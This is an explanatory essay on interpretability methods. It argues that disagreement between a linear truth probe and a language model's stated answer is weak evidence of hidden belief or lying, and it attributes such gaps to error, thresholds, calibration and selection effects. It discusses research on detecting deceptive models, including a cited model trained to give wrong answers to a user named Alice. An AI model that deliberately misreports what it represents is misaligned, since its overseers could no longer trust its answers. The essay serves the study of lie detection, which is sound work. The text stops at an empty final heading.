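# Why disagreement between a probe and a language model's answer is weak evidence of hidden belief

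## The inference from a probe reading to a hidden belief

Researchers use probes to study whether a language model that gives a false answer "knows better". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Sometimes the probe classifies a statement as false but the model, when asked, answers that it is true. Some researchers take this probe-output disagreement as a sign of hidden belief, meaning that the model takes the statement to be false while stating that it is true. But the disagreement can also arise in many ways that involve no conflict of belief, and it is weak evidence of hidden belief until researchers rule those out.

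### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of stages called layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in one of the early probing experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

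After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. For example, after "Mike Trout plays for the", a model might predict "Angels", the name of a baseball team (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*).

Information flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "The earth is round", the hidden state for "round" can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, while the one for "The" can't reflect any word after it. If the model computes a judgement on the statement's truth, that judgement should be present at the end of the statement, so researchers usually read the hidden state at the last word or the full stop, in a middle or late layer.

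### Training a probe

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h; w·h is the sum of each weight times its number; b is a constant; and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, w·h + b is 1.0 and p is 0.73. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The probe reading is the number 0.73, or the label that follows from it.

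To find w and b, researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each one through the model, save the hidden state, and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The language model does not change, and the probe receives only the hidden states, never the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. If the probe works, w gives a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from the average of the true ones works about as well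 as more complex methods.

Researchers supply the labels, and a probe learns to predict them from hidden states. Nothing in the probe's training refers to what the model believes.

### Two ways of getting the stated answer

The obvious way to get a model's answer is to let it write freely and find the verdict in the text. An alternative is to compare the probabilities the model gives to a few permitted answers, such as YES and NO, and take the most probable one. The logit margin is the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO, so the answer is YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative.

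A model can give different answers when it must choose between two words than when it replies in free text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a family of models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 94.3% of the time when limited to two answer words and 84.8% of the time in free text, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word. So a probe could disagree with a model's answer in one format and agree with it in the other.

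### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a probe gives three true statements readings of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three false statements readings of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all six as true and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. Yet it ranks them well. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. Here, eight of the nine true-false pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.70 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

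A probe is well calibrated if its readings match the share of statements that are true. For example, about 80 of every 100 statements given a reading of 0.8 should be true; if only 60 are, the probe is overconfident at that level. Even a well-calibrated reading is not the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a stock forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle whose tips are always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions.

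### The early claims

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true gave at most 52% accuracy, and adding a few worked examples before the question gave about 54% on average. The paper describes the probe as extracting what the model "believes", and concludes that a model might "know" that a statement it has just produced is false. The body of the paper mostly puts these words in quotation marks, but the title uses "Knows" without them.

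That comparison is weak evidence of hidden belief. If the probe is right 71% of the time and the model's answers are right 54% of the time, the two must disagree on at least 17% of the items, whatever the model believes. Answers so close to chance also hardly express a view for the probe to contradict. Azaria and Mitchell offer three explanations for false output that don't involve deception. First, a model commits to one token at a time, so once it has written "Pluto is the smallest" it has little chance of a correct ending. Second, when there are many correct completions, a single wrong one can be more probable than any of them. Third, models often sample at random among likely words.

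The probe's classifications also depended on the threshold. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the probe on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76 but only 64% accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on part of the data moved it to about 0.88 and raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. A sentence with a reading of 0.7 counts as true under the first threshold and false under the second, so changing the threshold can create or remove a disagreement with the model even though the model stays the same.

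A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had trained probes with no labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, attaches "Yes" and then "No" to the same question and reads both hidden states. Call the two probe readings p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two readings to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both, which adds 0.25 to the loss, while readings of 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. The second term also pushes readings toward 0 and 1, so a 0.99 from such a probe does not mean the model is 99% sure.

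Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%. The models' stated answers, taken from the probabilities of the answer words, were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% when the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that both answers came up equally often. That adjustment closed more than half of the gap without using hidden states. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's stated answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed at about 83%. This result is more suggestive, but they report in a footnote that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. They present their work as a step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say", and note that they did not test any case of active lying.

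Later writers have often been less careful. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes Azaria and Mitchell's result as a form of "self-awareness" in models. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) starts from the claim that models can hold knowledge they do not report, and uses a forensic test for guilty knowledge to look for it.

### Five premises

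Take a statement p that the probe classifies as false and the model states to be true. To get from there to a hidden belief, all of the following have to hold:

1. The probe tracks truth, and not something that merely accompanies truth in its training data.
2. It does so on this item; the reading is not a plain error.
3. The hidden state it reads is one the model uses.
4. The stated answer expresses a stable commitment to p.
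5. The reading and the answer concern the same proposition in the same context.

The conclusion is that the model represents not-p while stating p. The argument is risky even if each premise looks fairly safe. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%.

High test accuracy does not establish the first premise. People can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and on such statements truth nearly coincides with other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that these early probes failed on statements containing "not", give examples such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". A probe that tracked either property would score about as well as one that tracked truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth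 probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

A probe can also track truth in general but give a wrong reading for a particular sentence. Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a reading of 0.99, but gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, a reading of 0.05. The low reading is not a good reason to conclude that the model doubts Durant plays basketball.

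Testing whether a model uses a hidden state requires changing the state and observing the output, because probe accuracy alone is not evidence of a causal effect. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run that used Toronto instead of Chicago, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. They placed their probes at the end of the statement, where the hidden states were among those that affected the answer.

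The commitment premise concerns the model's answer, which may change from one run to the next if the model samples its words. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sets a sensible minimum by crediting a model with a "default belief" only where the ordinary assistant, with no incentive to lie, takes the same stance consistently across five sampled responses. There is also some evidence against the idea that a model holds a fixed internal verdict while its answers change. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first turn in a conversation, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on.

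It is easy to overlook that the probe reading and the stated answer should come from the same context. Azaria and Mitchell's probe read each statement by itself, while the model gave its answer after a series of labelled examples, so the two measurements came from different inputs. A similar problem arises when the measurements are taken at different times. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a guessing-game experiment in which a model answers questions about a secret concept and the researchers later read out that concept from the model. The later readout can show which concept the model favours at that point, but not whether it had already settled on that concept when it gave the earlier answer.

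### Lying and self-deception

Even if all five premises hold, they don't show that the model is lying. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it to be true. The conclusion establishes that the model made a statement and, at most, that it believed the statement was false, but not that it intended anyone to believe it. An actor on stage also says things he believes to be false, but he isn't lying because he doesn't intend the audience to believe them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly distinguish strategic deception, which aims to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, from stating known falsehoods with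 no such aim. They cite a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably just carries out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

Self-deception requires, at a minimum, that some motive or emotion lead a person to form and keep a false belief against the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). On the traditional account, the person believes both p and not-p, whereas a liar believes only not-p. A probe reading of "false" alongside an answer of "true" is consistent with both self-deception and lying. Some philosophers require only that the person sincerely avow p, not believe it, but critics reply that someone who merely avows p has not been deceived. All of these accounts of self-deception require a motive or emotion, and neither the probe reading nor the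 answer is evidence of one. The label matters in practice because a badly placed probe threshold can be fixed by changing a number, while a deceptive model requires much more.

### Where the confounds strike

A confound is a factor other than a conflict of belief that produces the disagreement. Measurement error in the probe weakens premise 2, and on the model's side it makes answers unsteady, which weakens premise 4. A shifted decision threshold also weakens premise 4, because it can turn a whole set of answers to YES whatever their content. A probe's failure to transfer to a kind of data it was not trained on weakens premises 1 and 2. Negation, surface cues, differences in item difficulty and rival properties such as popularity all weaken premise 1. If the rival property is another viewpoint, such as that of a character the model is playing, premise 5 is also in doubt. If the probe reads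 information that the model does not use, premise 3 is false.

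## Disagreement produced by ordinary error and uncertainty

Suppose a probe is right on 90% of a set of yes/no questions, the model's stated answers are right on 85%, and the two make their errors independently. The probe is right and the answer wrong on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. We can therefore expect them to disagree on 22% of questions, with the probe right in 61% of those disagreements, without assuming any conflict between what the model believes and what it says.

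Suppose the model has a hidden belief on 10 of 1,000 questions, and the probe and the answer disagree on all 10. Ordinary error would still produce about 218 disagreements on the other 990 questions, so only about 4% of all the disagreements would involve a hidden belief.

### When errors overlap

Real errors are rarely independent, partly because some questions are hard for the probe and the model alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two classifiers are wrong together. They apply it to pairs of models judging false claims, but it holds for any two sets of errors. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the errors have correlation ρ, then

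P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

With the error rates above (10% and 15%) and ρ = 0.3, the probe and the model are both wrong on 4.7% of questions, compared with 1.5% if their errors were independent. They disagree on 15.6% of questions, and the probe is right in 66% of those disagreements. At the highest correlation these error rates allow, about 0.79, the model is wrong on every question the probe gets wrong. They disagree on only 5% of questions, and the probe is right every time. Whatever the correlation, the more accurate of two measures is right in most of their disagreements, so finding that the probe is usually right when they disagree shows only that it is more accurate.

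A standard way to correct for chance comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared the errors of image classifiers with those of people. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected from independent errors is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 78% in the example. Their measure of consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

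A κ of 0 means that the probe and the model's answers agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. A low κ should be interpreted carefully, because κ can't be high when the two accuracies are very different, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. The highest possible κ is 0.77 for accuracies of 90% and 85%, and about 0.58 for accuracies of 71% and 50%.

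### Starting from the model's mistakes

Researchers often look for hidden knowledge by checking the probe's output on the questions a model got wrong. The model's accuracy on these questions is zero by construction. In the first example, where errors are independent, the probe is right on 90% of them, so its lead over the model grows from 5 points on the whole set to 90 points on this subset. Selecting the questions the probe got wrong would instead favor the model, whose answers are right on 85% of them.

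This is a case of regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for extreme scores on one measure, those cases tend to score less extremely on a second, because chance contributed to some of the first scores. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes this problem in psychological research on unconscious perception. He criticises studies that keep only the participants or trials that failed a test of awareness, and then report above-chance performance on another test as evidence of unconscious processing.

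Shanks simulated 200 participants with scores for awareness and performance that were correlated at 0.28, where zero meant chance on both. Participants with awareness scores of zero or less averaged 64 on performance, against 101 for the whole group. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their means, the expected performance score is the awareness score multiplied by the correlation. A group 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on awareness should therefore be only about 0.36 below the mean on performance. Shanks also cites earlier work in which models with a single underlying variable reproduced the pattern that supposedly showed unconscious processing. Similarly, a language model could have one uncertain estimate of whether a statement is true, which the probe and the answer both reflect with some noise.

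*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that extreme scores tend to be more moderate when the measurement is repeated. If a model samples its answers, it will correctly answer some of the questions it first got wrong when researchers ask them again. Comparing the probe with that second answer would be fairer than comparing it with the one used to select the questions.

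*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested a probe on trials that language models got wrong. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight actions, added a block of random tokens, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. In the median model, the probe picked the right action on 29% of the failed trials, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Information about the right action therefore often remained in the hidden state, but *Legible Failures* notes that this average does not identify any individual trial as one where the model had the answer.

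They also ran tests on all trials, which avoids the selection problem. A score based on whether the probe and the answer agreed separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's output probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) was only 0.025, with a confidence interval that included zero. When the researchers pushed hidden states towards the probe's choice wherever it disagreed with the answer, accuracy rose in all eight models tested. But between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been correct became wrong, which a test on only the model's mistakes would miss.

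### Liu and colleagues' study of disagreement

The arithmetic gives every verdict equal weight, but a probe reading of 0.51 is much weaker evidence than one of 0.99. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how confident probes and models were when they disagreed. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its hidden states favoured "no".

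The experiments used two models that were already old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. BoolQ has yes/no questions taken from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false claims written by crowdworkers. For SciQ, the experiments kept the correct answer and one wrong one, so that each question had two options. The model's stated answer was the option to which it gave the higher probability. The probe was linear, read the last hidden state of the final layer, and was trained on each dataset's labelled training questions. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent. Its last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, where this beat the probe.

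| Dataset | Model | Stated answer | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was always more accurate than the model, by less than a percentage point for GPT-J on BoolQ but by more than 20 on CREAK. If their errors were independent, GPT-J and its probe would disagree on 47% of BoolQ questions, and each would be right in about half of those disagreements. A probe and a model can therefore disagree often even when their accuracies are nearly equal.

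GPT-J's probes were also well calibrated, while the model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to this difference. The difference explains why many disagreements look starker than they are, since an overconfident model may give 95% to an answer that deserves 55%. It can't by itself explain the gap in accuracy, because shrinking every probability towards 50% would improve an overconfident model's calibration without moving any item across that threshold, so its answers would stay the same.

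#### Three kinds of disagreement

Each measure can be confidently right, uncertain or confidently wrong, which gives nine combinations. Liu and colleagues name three ways in which a probe can come out ahead:

- In confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is uncertain. The probe might give 55% to the right answer while the model gives 95% to the wrong one.
- In "deception", the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is confident in the right one.
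- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model do well on different items. The probe is confidently right on some where the model is uncertain, and the model is confidently right on others where the probe is uncertain.

They put "deception" in quotation marks because they took the word from earlier work. They make no claim about intentions and say the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

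Of the three kinds of disagreement (deception, confabulation and heterogeneity), only deception could be evidence of hidden belief. In confabulation, the probe finds no firm belief for the answer to contradict. In heterogeneity, either the probe or the model is always close to undecided. For example, if the probe gives "true" a probability of 48% and the model gives it 52%, they count as disagreeing even though both are almost evenly split.

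On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other with confidence. The model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, but it also had many probe errors, so I would put little weight on those cases as evidence of hidden belief.

The models' answers there were too close to guessing to reflect a firm view, as were OPT-6.7b's in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. A probe that is 71% accurate would disagree with a coin flip half the time and be right in 71% of those disagreements.

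A probe and a model can also confidently contradict each other through ordinary error. Suppose both are well calibrated, both are 95% confident on the same 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. They will contradict each other on about 95 items, and each will be right on about half of those.

#### What the combination and the fine-tuned model add

The combined prediction in the table is

p_combined = λ·p_probe + (1 − λ)·p_model

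Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, choosing the weight λ using 500 validation questions from each dataset. With λ = 0.5, if the probe assigns the right answer a probability of 45% and the model assigns it 90%, the combination assigns it 67.5% and gets the question right. The combination was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. The gains were tiny on BoolQ and CREAK, but on SciQ, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads what the model believes and the answer is a distorted version of that belief, because then adding the answer should not help. The model's answers evidently drew on information that the linear probe missed.

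The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the model is given none. The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT2-XL, training it further on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model, so these results don't show what the original "knew", but they suggest that labelled training accounts for a good part of the probe's advantage.

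The study reports only one prompt template per experiment, and the authors think better prompts could substantially change the mix of disagreements, especially on CREAK. They tested only linear probes, although probes restricted to fewer of the hidden state's numbers gave similar results except under the tightest restriction. The mix also varied so much between datasets that the mix in one is a poor guide to the mix in another.

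### Confidence in newer models

Gorbett and colleagues ran a close variant of the analysis on newer models. They tested 15 open models, including GPT-J, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the items on which the model was most confident and compared how well the probe and the model's own probability ranked true claims above false ones.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the models were wrong on 39% of these confident items, and a logistic probe led by a median of 0.30 AUROC. On BoolQ the models were wrong on 17%, and the lead was 0.12. For GPT-J the lead ranged from 0.21 to 0.54 across five datasets, while for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model it was never above 0.06. Model size does not fully explain this difference, because the lead was 0.31 to 0.42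 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers ran every model without its chat template and with reasoning switched off, which may have made some answers unusually poor. They also selected items by the model's confidence and not the probe's, so their figures do not measure how often a confident probe contradicted a confident model.

Requiring a confident probe reading helps only if the probe's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes on models used as graders were generally better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. But in medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found an average gap of 0.341 between the probes' raw confidence and their accuracy, even though the probes ranked statements well. Rescaling the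 readings cut the gap to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that researchers usually accept. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a probe on statements that were neither true nor false, and the probe confidently labelled most of them as one or the other.

The model's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on arithmetic problems with errors planted in the earlier steps. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only extreme values, and the high and low groups had indistinguishable error rates. A probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but was close to chance at predicting whether an error would lead to a wrong final answer. The paper calls this "knowing but not saying". But a model can recover from a planted error, so a probe that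 confidently detects one doesn't contradict a confident final answer.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the dataset as Gorbett and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while measures based on the models' outputs reached only 0.44 to 0.64. On SciQ and two other standard datasets, Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier on its hidden states. They explain the TruthfulQA result by saying that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. On this reading, the probe has learned from the labels to predict the correct answer, and the model's false answer expresses its belief.

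## Answers shifted by thresholds, labels and format

A model can answer wrongly even when its scores for YES and NO separate true statements from false ones. The error then arises at the last step, when the model turns the scores into a word. A probe that reads an earlier hidden state will disagree with that word, but the disagreement may reflect only where the cutoff between YES and NO lies.

### From the logit margin to a word

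To score a possible next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state h by a list of weights that belongs to that token. If u is the list for YES minus the list for NO, the logit margin for an item x is

m(x) = u·h(x)

The sign of the margin m determines the model's answer, so the margin works like a linear probe without the constant b. Training fits a probe's threshold to the task, but the model's threshold stays at zero wherever the margins fall.

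Suppose three true statements have margins of 3.4, 3.1 and 2.9, and three false ones have 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and gets half of them right. But every true statement scores above every false one, which gives an AUROC of 1, and a cutoff of 2.75 would make all six answers correct. The threshold offset is the mean margin divided by the standard deviation, here 2.7/0.49, or about 5.5. An accurate probe would disagree with this model on exactly the three false statements, classifying them as false when the model says they are true. The misplaced cutoff is enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks like lying.

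### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. They took 30 logical argument structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 sets of premises. They paired each set with its valid conclusion and with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed the conclusion, for example by adding or removing a "not". The model had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. It answered YES to all 1,200 arguments, and still did when the researchers swapped the order of the two options in the prompt.

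They then trained linear probes on 29 of the structures and tested them on the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure. The probes had an AUROC of 0.964 and were 89.8% accurate. If their errors fell evenly on valid and invalid conclusions, they would classify about 600 conclusions as invalid, about 540 of them correctly. Someone who compared only the probe readings with the answers could conclude that the model recognised those 540 conclusions as invalid and endorsed them anyway.

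The logit margin of YES over NO, which needs no probe or training, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information the probes could read had therefore reached the model's output scores. The margins were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES, whether the conclusion was valid or not.

To test this explanation, the researchers fitted a single cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cutoff, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, gave the same accuracy. Moving the cutoff can't add information about any particular conclusion, because the same cutoff applies to all of them.

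Putting four worked examples before the question had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The order of the items changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79), so the examples did a little more than shift the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning adds computation as well as shifting the threshold.

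A model with this offset would answer YES to anything, so its YES to a particular invalid conclusion is no evidence of how it treats that conclusion. The offset doesn't prove that the model has no hidden beliefs, since a model trained to agree with everything would have one too. Training the model to please people is unlikely to have caused this offset, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, from before that stage of training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

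The larger Qwen3 models had no such problem with the threshold:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with two permitted words | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

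In the 4B and 8B models, about half the margins were positive, as they should be, and the probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01. The 8B model's accuracy was lower in free text mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither answer word, and the researchers scored these as wrong. It was 93.7% accurate on the rest.

### The same model under different prompts

If the threshold causes the errors, accuracy should change whenever a new prompt shifts the offset. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, giving 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations with meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance even when the margins ranked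 the items well. Accuracy varied two to eight times as much across prompts as the AUROC of the margins did. Fitting a cutoff for each configuration reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022.

So the number of probe-output disagreements found with a single prompt partly reflects the choice of prompt. A cutoff fitted on one phrasing also doesn't transfer reliably to others. For the 0.6B model, such a cutoff gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

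*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports similar effects when models were asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. One base model, OLMo 2 7B, called 89% of a set of chat messages AI-written when the prompt named the options in one order, and none when the order was reversed. Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts was AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should move an ideal judge's log-odds by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds moved by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six fully trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. One sentence of background can therefore outweigh considerable evidence from the text itself.

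### Rankings that run backwards

The other 30 of the 120 configurations used arbitrary symbols as labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. In these, the larger models' margins were inverted. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked conclusions that don't follow above ones that do. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, because subtracting the same number from every margin leaves their order unchanged. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model still computed the verdict but attached it to the wrong symbol.

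Laubrock argues that thresholds can't fully explain gaps between probes and answers, citing cases like the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B on negated statements about geography. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's answer scores had an AUROC of only about 0.27, meaning they tended to rank false statements above true ones. The model also answered "False" almost every time, so its threshold was shifted too. Training it to imitate example dialogues corrected both the ranking and the threshold.

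Laubrock also produced a consistent inversion, which looks more like deliberate misreporting than a uniform YES does, through entirely honest training. Trained on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples, OLMo 2 7B learned to distinguish human-written from AI-written news almost perfectly on new articles of the same kind. On short chat messages, however, its answer scores ranked the texts backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.34, while a probe on the same model reached about 0.82. The model had learned signs of AI authorship that hold for news but mislead for chat. A researcher who saw only the chat results would find that the model represents the right answer but tends to state the wrong one, even though its training never rewarded false answers.

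### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the margin to sort the cases in which a model's answers carry no information:

- In miscalibration, the margin ranks items well but sits on one side of zero. A fitted cutoff should restore most of the accuracy.
- In concealment, a probe ranks items well but the margin is near chance. The information is in the hidden state, but the weights that produce the answer don't pick it up, so moving the cutoff won't help.
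- In absence, both the probe and the margin are near chance, and there is no verdict to recover.

"Concealment" here describes where information gets lost and implies no intention to hide it. Qwen3-0.6B's results on the logic task showed mostly miscalibration. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, which reflects a small amount of concealment.

A method like this could produce false gaps if the probe picked up something other than a verdict, as it partly did on the logic task. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusion, because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. The researchers therefore built a second task in which the wording doesn't hint at the answer. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two up, and the model has to say whether a proposed final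 position is right. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to chance, as they should be when a model can't do the task, which supports the claim that the method doesn't produce large spurious gaps. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's advantage over chance was less than half of the probe's, which weakens the idea that the threshold explains nearly all of the gap between the probe and the model's answers.

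Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the threshold inside a model. Their method also relies on one-word answers. When models wrote their own conclusions, visible features of the text or simple measures of difficulty predicted correctness at least as well as the probes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, although their questions are about actions, not truth. They asked 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. From the answers they estimated each model's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes good uses from bad) and its criterion (how readily it answers Yes). Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had opposite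 biases, one towards No and the other towards Yes.

To move the criterion directly, Dong and colleagues made a copy of a model, pushed the copy's hidden states in the direction associated with Yes answers, and trained the original to match the copy's answer probabilities. All four models trained this way became more likely to answer Yes. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, although for two of them the data were too noisy to rule out a modest one. On other benchmarks, the AUROC of the models' answer scores changed by no more than about 0.02. A model's answers can therefore change substantially while its ability to tell the cases apart stays about the same.

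### Preferences for particular words

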